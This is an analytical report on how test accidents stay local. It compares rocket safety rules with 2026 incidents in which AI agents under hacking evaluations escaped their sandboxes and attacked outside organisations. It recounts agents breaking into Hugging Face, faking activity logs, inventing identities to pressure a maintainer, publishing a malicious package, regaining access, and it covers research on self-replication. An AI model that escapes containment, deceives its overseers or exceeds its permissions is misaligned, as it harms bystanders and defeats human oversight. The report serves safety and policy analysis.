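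A more serious objection is that a virus that closely matches an old sample has not necessarily come from a laboratory freezer. In 1995 at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia caught Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, and about 300 died. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory was using, and many investigators suspected a leak. But genetically similar viruses caused further outbreaks from 2000 onwards, far from any laboratory that worked with them, and had hardly changed in the meantime. Some of the investigators then reconsidered whether there had been a leak.

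This only slightly weakens the case for a leak in 1977. Human influenza has changed steadily wherever scientists have followed it, and nobody has found a natural way for it to stay unchanged for 27 years. A laboratory or vaccine-trial origin is very probable, but which of the two is much less certain. Chinese scientists isolated the virus in two separate regions at about the same time, which might point to a trial involving many people, but a single infected technician could also have started the outbreak if the virus had been spreading unnoticed for months.

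If the 1977 influenza came from a vaccine trial, it was a development accident, and the only clear example among these cases of one that did harm worldwide. If a technician caught the virus during other research, it was a research accident like the SARS infections, though it spread much farther.

The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. WHO (2025) said that a laboratory leak and a natural spillover from animals both remained possible. South Asian Herald reported in *Gabbard releases declassified Covid origin files reigniting lab leak debate* that US intelligence agencies had issued no new consensus after a release of declassified files in 2026.

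## What kept most test accidents local, and whether AI developers have it

Tests of rockets and aircraft have mostly hurt people close by, partly because blast and debris travel only a limited distance and wreckage can't multiply as a virus or a computer worm does. Governments and manufacturers also put many dangerous tests in empty places, built rockets that they could destroy in flight and, in some countries, set legal limits on the risk to the public. AI developers get almost none of these protections automatically.

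### How far blast and debris can reach

An explosion spreads its energy through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. The radius R within which it can do a given kind of damage, such as knocking down a brick wall, therefore grows only with the cube root of its energy E:

R₂ / R₁ = (E₂ / E₁)^(1/3)

The radius of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, so doubling the radius takes eight times the energy. Castle Bravo released 2.5 times the energy its planners expected, but its blast reached only about 36% further than it would have at the expected energy. Flattening houses 10,000 kilometres away would take roughly a trillion times the energy needed to flatten them at one kilometre. Bravo harmed distant islanders because the wind carried its fallout, which does not follow the cube-root rule.

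How far wreckage can travel depends mainly on its speed. Ignoring air resistance, a fragment with speed v can travel at most v²/g over flat ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 100 metres per second it lands within about a kilometre, and at 1,000 metres per second within about 100 kilometres. Distance therefore protects people much better from slow machines, such as a rocket seconds after lift-off, than from fast ones, such as Starship's upper stage.

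### Where tests take place

American space rockets usually take off from a coast and fly out over the ocean, so most that fail come down in water. China built its Xichang launch centre inland, largely for military security, in a valley with villages nearby.

US rules for commercial launches allow some operators to rely on distance alone. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator using "physical containment" must map a hazard area, show that the rocket lacks the energy to endanger anyone outside it, and clear the public from it. A small rocket on a short flight might meet these conditions, but a rocket bound for orbit could not, because it carries enough energy to come down almost anywhere along its path.

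An exclusion zone also works only if somebody enforces it, which nobody did around the R-16 at Baikonur.

### Stopping a rocket in flight

A rocket launched over the ocean can turn back towards land, so many rockets carry a flight safety system. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines this as a system that limits the danger to the public by bringing about "a controlled ending to vehicle flight". The system may blow the rocket apart or just cut its engines. The pieces still fall, but somewhere less dangerous than where the rocket was heading.

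Operators set limits around the planned path before launch. The system must end the flight if live data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, or if tracking data become invalid and the rocket might cross one undetected. The limits must allow for the delay before the system responds, and must be set so that destroying the rocket would not put more people at risk than letting it fly on.

### The legal limits on risk to the public

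An operator in the United States may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 0.0001, or an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. A casualty is a death or serious injury. Since a 2016 rule, the FAA has required operators to add together the risks from debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. The risk to people in aircraft has a separate limit.

Also, no individual member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in a given launch. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the same two limits in 2014, partly so that no public casualties would be expected for many years.

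Suppose a new rocket has a 0.05 chance of failing over land, and its wreckage would injure or kill everyone in an area of 0.001 square kilometres. If ten people live in each square kilometre under its path, the expected number of casualties is

0.05 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.0005.

That is five times the limit. Over land with one person per square kilometre, the figure is 0.00005, half the limit. The operator can therefore meet the limit by moving the launch, even though the rocket is just as likely to fail. To meet it at the more crowded site, the operator would have to cut the chance of failure to 0.01.

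The risk at the emptier site could still exceed the individual limit. If the wreckage is equally likely to land anywhere within ten square kilometres, each of the ten residents faces a risk of 0.05 × 0.001 / 10, or five in a million. The operator would have to clear the area or choose a path that spread the risk more widely.

eCFR also includes a rule about how much harm a failure would do if it happened. In the example, a failure over the more crowded land would cause 0.01 casualties on average. If that figure is above 0.001, the operator needs a means of aborting the flight, unless the rocket has already proved reliable enough to satisfy the regulator. An untested rocket can hardly have done that.

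These limits do not protect the operator's own launch crew. People working on other projects at the same site are protected by looser limits than the public. Even if every operator complied, most of those killed would probably still be insiders.

### How much the precautions explain

None of the ten fatal accidents in the earlier table happened under these US launch limits, so the limits cannot explain why the bystanders who died were all close to the test. Physics explains most of that. The number of bystanders killed depended more on where the machine came down. The XB-29 killed 21 bystanders because it was flying over Seattle with an engine fire. Over a desert, the same fire would probably have killed only the crew.

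The number of bystander deaths is therefore low partly because of where and how people chose to test. Anyone who expects AI tests to harm few outsiders needs to show that AI developers take comparable precautions.

### Distance on a computer network

A command sent over the internet does not weaken with distance, and it uses the victim's own equipment. An AI agent that deletes a hospital's records does not need enough energy to wreck a building, because the hospital's computers carry out the deletion. Reaching eight times as many machines might take only a longer list of addresses.

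Networks also have barriers, such as passwords, firewalls and differences between programs. An attack that works on one make of router may fail on another. But a company on another continent may have weaker barriers than the developer's neighbour.

### Isolation has to be built

Rocket operators can launch over the ocean, but AI developers cannot move a test to an empty part of the internet, because almost every machine on it belongs to somebody. The closest equivalent is a set of computers with no outside connection, which can be inconvenient because an agent may need to download software to do its task.

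OpenAI intended the sandbox in its July 2026 evaluation to have no internet access, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. A test of hacking ability is especially hard to contain, because the agent is practising the skill it would need to escape. Nobody can list every flaw an agent might find in a sandbox, whereas engineers can calculate whether a rocket has the energy to fly beyond its hazard area.

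### Shutdown depends on noticing

An AI agent is easy to turn off if it runs on the developer's computers and somebody knows it needs turning off. In July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, KQED reported. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) argued that engineers watching the test in real time should have been able to stop it sooner.

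Monitoring can also fail because the records are false. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A developer could copy the rocket rule about invalid tracking data and pause every agent whose logs stop or contradict each other. This would interrupt some harmless tests, just as the rocket rule sometimes requires destroying a rocket that would have stayed on course. But pausing an agent does much less damage than destroying a rocket, so AI developers have less reason to wait until they are sure.

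### What the law requires before release

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

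| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

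All three laws cover unreleased models to some extent. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the same two duties for New York.

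Large developers in California must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential online portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. New York's rule is slightly stricter because the state must agree to any other schedule, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

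The public learns much less. California requires detailed transparency reports only when a developer deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to others. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. A company could therefore use a model in-house for a year without publishing a report on it, and the summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law.

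None of the three laws sets a maximum probability of harm, so they have no equivalent of the one-in-10,000 limit for rockets. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers set their own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims.

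Copying the rocket limit for AI would be difficult. Launch engineers can estimate the chance of failure from past flights, the debris area from the rocket's design and the population from a census. Nobody has good estimates of how often an AI agent will escape or how many machines it could damage, so for now a numerical limit would mostly be a guess. Regulators could still require specific precautions, such as testing on disconnected computers.

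Illinois comes closest to requiring permission before development. From January 2027, large developers may not develop a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is more like registering a business than showing that a launch is safe.

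### The European Union's uncertain coverage

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act seems to go further in one respect. Under its preamble, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models are to report a serious incident caused by a model's "development or use". According to National Law Review, the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 did not delay these providers' duties.

It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Pistillo calls the coverage of internal use an open question. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models. For AI systems, which are products built with models, it also covers "putting into service", which can include a company's own use within the EU. The Act excludes research, testing and development before either step,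 and also excludes models built solely for scientific research. The testing exclusion does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a sandbox may not count as such a test.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary AI code of practice agree to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

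### Whether OpenAI had to report the July break-in

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident. It covers death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The only category that does not require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

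Arnold and Llerena concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face arguably did not meet this definition. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident might count as happening outside a test meant to provoke such behavior. But it was unclear in July whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and it was even harder to show that a break-in with little financial damage had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

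Bailey said more flatly that none of the three laws would have required the incident to be reported. A California emergency services official agreed about that state's law, telling a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The evidence that agents had faked their logs came out later that month. It strengthens the case that there was deception, but does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

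Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information, since the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials may need to investigate to establish deception or increased risk, yet these laws require a company to report only after such facts are apparent. They would require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed.

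After each flight, even a harmless one, US rules require rocket operators to review the data for any anomaly that matters to public safety. They must deal with any such anomaly before the rocket flies again, as necessary to protect the public. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to fix its sandbox before running the next such evaluation, even if the agents had damaged nothing.

### California's plans to tighten its law

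OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In 2024 he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting down models. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the July incident.

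*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations the agencies released in November. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training and development as well as after release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

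These proposals would bring AI testing closer to rocket testing, but they are not yet law. The power to order a shutdown would also help only once officials knew something was wrong. In July the company running the test took days to connect the attack with its own agents, so a state office would probably have been slower. Independent checks on the sandbox before a test seem more likely to prevent that kind of accident.

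### Where AI testing has the advantage

AI testing is in some ways easier to control than a rocket launch. A developer can record every command an agent sends and keep the record on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter. Rocket investigators often work from broken hardware and a few seconds of data, and they may never find the full cause, as with Brazil's VLS-1.

The hardware also helps keep AI accidents local. A large model needs specialised chips, usually in a few data centres, so the developer can cut its power or network connection from one place. The developer can also pause an agent, inspect what it has done and let it continue, which is impossible with a rocket in flight. The developer has this control only while the model stays on its machines, and stopping the model does not undo damage it has already done elsewhere.

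AI developers' greatest advantage is probably that they can repeat their tests. A rocket company may get only a few test flights of a new design, each of which can destroy the rocket, whereas an AI developer can run the same evaluation thousands of times against imitation companies on a disconnected network. If an agent makes no attempt to escape in n independent runs, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of attempts is below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one attempt more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 runs without an attempt, that limit is one in 1,000.

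Such a result could still be too weak for a company that runs agents at scale. At a rate of one in 1,000, a million runs would produce about a thousand escape attempts. The calculation also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in the real system as in the imitation one. If it can tell the two apart, thousands of runs without an escape attempt may be poor evidence of what it will do with a real connection.

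## AI systems that reached outside organisations during testing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, acted against outside people and organisations. The testers were measuring how well models could hack, mostly with some safeguards off. Many of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock target and retrieve hidden text. The agents at the four companies got past the isolation that should have kept them off the internet, while AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

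Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI models for their developers, had built the tests in the last seven rows of this table.

| Test | When | Outsiders affected | Known harm | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own test | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Private code and data copied | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face's security team, though many runs had also ended |
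| AISI, its own test | 25–28 July | An open-source project and its maintainers | None found | AISI, 28 July | AISI stopped the runs |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | One third party | Settings changed, one person's details read | Anthropic, August | The run used up its budget |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | One company | User data downloaded, an account deleted | Anthropic, 24 July | The company's system stopped responding |
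| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 15 systems | A security firm's database entered | Anthropic, 24 July | The session timed out |
| Anthropic, research prototype | April or later | At least one company | Files downloaded | Anthropic, 24 July | The model stopped |
| OpenAI | May | One website | Break-in | Irregular told OpenAI in late July | Unclear |
| Meta | May | One company | Internal systems changed | Irregular told Meta in late July | Unclear |
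| Google | May | Three companies | Break-ins | Irregular told Google in late July | The model stopped |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. An internal research prototype carried out most of the break-in. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form. OpenAI (2026) first called the prototype a "pre-release model", but said a week later that it had never planned to release it. A law requiring safety tests only before release would therefore not have applied to the prototype.

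The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters within 13 hours of first running code on one part of its systems. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied passwords, keys and some private data, including one file from a user's account. The agents also changed a private repository, but none of their changes got into software that Hugging Face released.

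OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. These figures are fairly rough. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they left much of it to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale.

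The attack did less harm to other services. The agents got into four accounts, each on a different service, using login details that people had accidentally left public. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the remaining two. OpenAI has seen no wider damage to those services. One agent also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

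Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion themselves and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model had caused it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI took longer, discovering that its own test was responsible a week after the intrusion ended and twelve days after the agents reached the internet. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents had gained control of a cluster of computers. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the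 same credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day.

It is not entirely clear what ended the attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team with stopping it, but METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that the attack wound down afterwards. OpenAI stopped the evaluation only after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the prototype's family, but it found one more running on 29 July.

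### The fake contributors at AISI

AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them during one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source program, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

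The agent researched the people who maintained the program and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. It also tried to get real people to run files it sent them. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

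AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being alert.

This may not strictly be a development accident, because both models were already in use outside the companies that made them. But it seems reasonable to include it, because AISI was testing them in configurations no customer could get, and any harm would have come from the test.

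### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It told the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed anything.

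In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic's July account said the model had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. Anthropic's later assessment described more harm. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private data including chat histories, and deleted a user's account.

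Mythos 5 affected the most systems. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems ran the package before PyPI's security system removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware, which would explain why the damage was limited. But one firm's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to get into that firm's database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

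The research prototype broke into systems unrelated to its test, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In July Anthropic presented the stop as encouraging. Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original stop may have been luck, although the model might still have stopped later in the other replays.

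Anthropic's first search also missed an incident, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. The model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it gained administrator access to the outside system, changed that system's settings and read one person's private information.

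Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious as these four. That is fairly reassuring, but the search relied on automatic filters to pick out 9.2 million transcripts and on Claude to read them. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

### One testing firm and four AI companies

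Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that the break-ins disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were parts of the same issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. The article dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest were in January and April.

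OpenAI disclosed its case in August, in the same statement as its models' part in the AISI incident. The fictional target in one of Irregular's exercises happened to share a name with a real website, and the model broke into that website. By then Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had created an "accidental-cyberattacks" tag for such incidents.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and a letter to Meta from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) notes that the company did not identify the victim. People familiar with the incident said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Nobody has publicly established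 what those changes were, so it is hard to judge how serious the harm was.

Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies that shared names with fictional ones. Google did not disclose this until September, after The Wall Street Journal had approached it. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that the model had stopped in all three cases and that the companies now knew about the break-ins (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing because it believed the model had done no harm and had withdrawn once it identified a real company (Willison). The three companies might disagree that there was no harm, since the model had broken into their systems.

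Most of these incidents came to light because of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the faulty test environment until that search. Irregular then told the other developers within days. The incidents from the spring had gone unnoticed for about two to three months, and the one from January for about seven. The exception was AISI's incident, which its own monitoring caught.

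### Why the counts are not accident rates

The share of runs that went wrong depends heavily on which runs are counted. AISI's figures give one bad run in 12. Anthropic's first review found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search found seven in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. Anthropic's second rate is lower almost entirely because the wider search added a very large number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely.

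The conditions were also unusual. Nearly all the agents had instructions to hack something, and testers had turned off filters that normally block this. Some agents had tasks with no solution. AISI had misconfigured some of its instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. An AI agent writing a company's accounting software faces none of these conditions, so nobody can work out its accident rate from these tests.

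Rates of misbehaviour in AISI's test varied widely between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore much weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave than nine independent failures would be.

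Accidents are hard to count for the same reason. Anthropic's four runs against one company could count as four accidents or one, and everything that happened in Irregular's tests could count as a single accident with many victims. The break-in at Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, but it would not make sense to count each agent as a separate accident.

Finally, the counts include only what somebody found and chose to publish. Google's case might still be secret if a newspaper had not asked about it. A useful rate would need a fixed kind of test, a record of every run (including the harmless ones), and the same search for incidents at every company.

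### Negligence or misalignment

Many security specialists see these incidents as ordinary carelessness. Forrester, a business consultancy, titled its comment *An AI Security Facepalm*. Irregular's spokesperson denied that the Meta case was a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's incidents a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four model failures. Constantin argues that a model that attacks things in what it takes to be an exercise is only doing what the exercise requires.

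In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents misusing a shared internal service during an ExploitGym evaluation, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that by the end of July there were also public allegations of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

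Safety researchers are more worried about what the agents did once they had the chance. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

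In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. It later withdrew that explanation, and now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

The change is based mainly on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model, piece by piece, the information it had received during its run. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real in its written reasoning.

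The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet reliably kept it from publishing the package as planned.

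These replays are imperfect evidence because they started partway through a run in which the model had already misbehaved, and the edited material may not have looked natural. Anthropic also found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Still, the replays make it hard to argue that the model was simply deceived by its instructions.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it accessed the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining access was read-only. A clearer description of what was off limits might have prevented most of the harm from that model, and the testers could have written one with almost no effort.

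Gemini and Opus 4.7 both worked in Irregular's faulty environment, and both reached real companies whose names resembled those of their targets. Gemini withdrew, if Google's description is right, while Opus 4.7 kept going in all four runs. The faulty environment explains how both models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 did so much more damage. This was not a controlled experiment, and Google has published far less detail than Anthropic.

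Kapoor and Narayanan accept both explanations, which seems right. Proper isolation would have kept the models in Irregular's tests away from real companies however badly they behaved, and a better-behaved model would have done little harm even with an open connection. The testers' mistakes also helped bring out the bad behaviour. METR found that the agents at OpenAI that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that nobody had realised were impossible. AISI's case is harder to blame on the test alone, because in some runs the agent acted against outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

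### How much harm left the test site

The harm in these incidents reached outsiders. The agents broke into about ten outside organisations, not counting individual accounts on other services. The number may be lower, because some models may have broken into the same company. Several went after real companies that shared names with Irregular's fictional ones, and Opus 4.7 found accounts on its victim's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. The number may also be higher, because the research prototype got into several neighbouring systems and Anthropic has not said how many owners they had.

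Most victims of these AI tests were bystanders, unlike in rocket and aircraft tests, where insiders were the main victims. The main insider harmed was OpenAI, whose agents also damaged its own research systems, and it had to rebuild a computer cluster. None of the outside organisations had agreed to take part, and some learned of the break-ins only when a developer contacted them.

The harm was small, with no known injuries. The worst confirmed losses are copied code, exposed personal data and credentials, one deleted user account, and the work of investigating and repairing the systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences against future cyberattacks, but that figure was not an estimate of the damage. Nothing in the published accounts comes close to a catastrophe as the American state laws define one.

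## Whether an escaped AI system would be stopped before worldwide harm

The AI agents that got out of tests in 2026 did little lasting damage to the organisations they reached. For a future escape to end in worldwide harm, an agent would usually have to do five things:

1. reach computers outside the test;
2. stay there, or get back in, after somebody tries to remove it;
3. gain computing power or money, so that it no longer depends on its developer;
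4. cause severe harm in many countries;
5. outlast people's efforts to stop it.

A fast accident could skip some of these five steps. An agent that crashed thousands of routers overnight would only have to escape and do the damage, and shutting it down the next morning would hardly matter. All five steps matter for slower harm, because people would have time to interrupt it.

Five steps sound like strong protection. If an escaped agent had a 30% chance at each step and the steps were independent, it would complete all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. But the same skills help at every step. Suppose that one escaped agent in ten is very capable and has a 90% chance at each step, while the other nine have about 23%. The average at each step is still about 30%, but the chance that an escape goes all the way is

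0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.23⁵ ≈ 0.06,

or about one in 17. These numbers are invented, but they show why the abilities of the best agents matter more than the average.

### Getting out and staying out

Agents have taken the first step several times. OpenAI says its agents first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan mention other cases at OpenAI that came to light later, in which agents exchanged messages through an old wiki and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

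The conditions of these tests made escape unusually likely. OpenAI later measured how often its models would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation, and found that the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the models had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This is reassuring for released products, but less so for unreleased models, which companies often test without those protections.

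The agents at OpenAI could also regain access after losing it. In early July, staff rebuilt an internal software server and accidentally erased the message board the agents had been using to share discoveries. By 8 July the agents had made another board and got back onto the internet. When the attack on Hugging Face wound down, they spent six more days breaking into OpenAI's own networks before an alert exposed them. But OpenAI did not report any copy of the model running anywhere else. The agents had taken over parts of other people's computers but still depended on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs.

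### Experiments on self-copying

To become independent of its developer, an agent would have to copy its weights and scaffolding to another machine and run them there. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides this ability into 201 tasks, covering getting resources, copying out weights, running copies and keeping them going. In 2025 the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It had more trouble passing cloud companies' identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

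*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covered thirty models from eight families. In early self-replication tests, the agent usually had access from the start to the machine it would copy itself to. Those tests left out the difficult step of breaking into that machine, which an escaped agent would have to do first.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested both abilities together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told each agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. The table gives their results for six models whose weights are not public.

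| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

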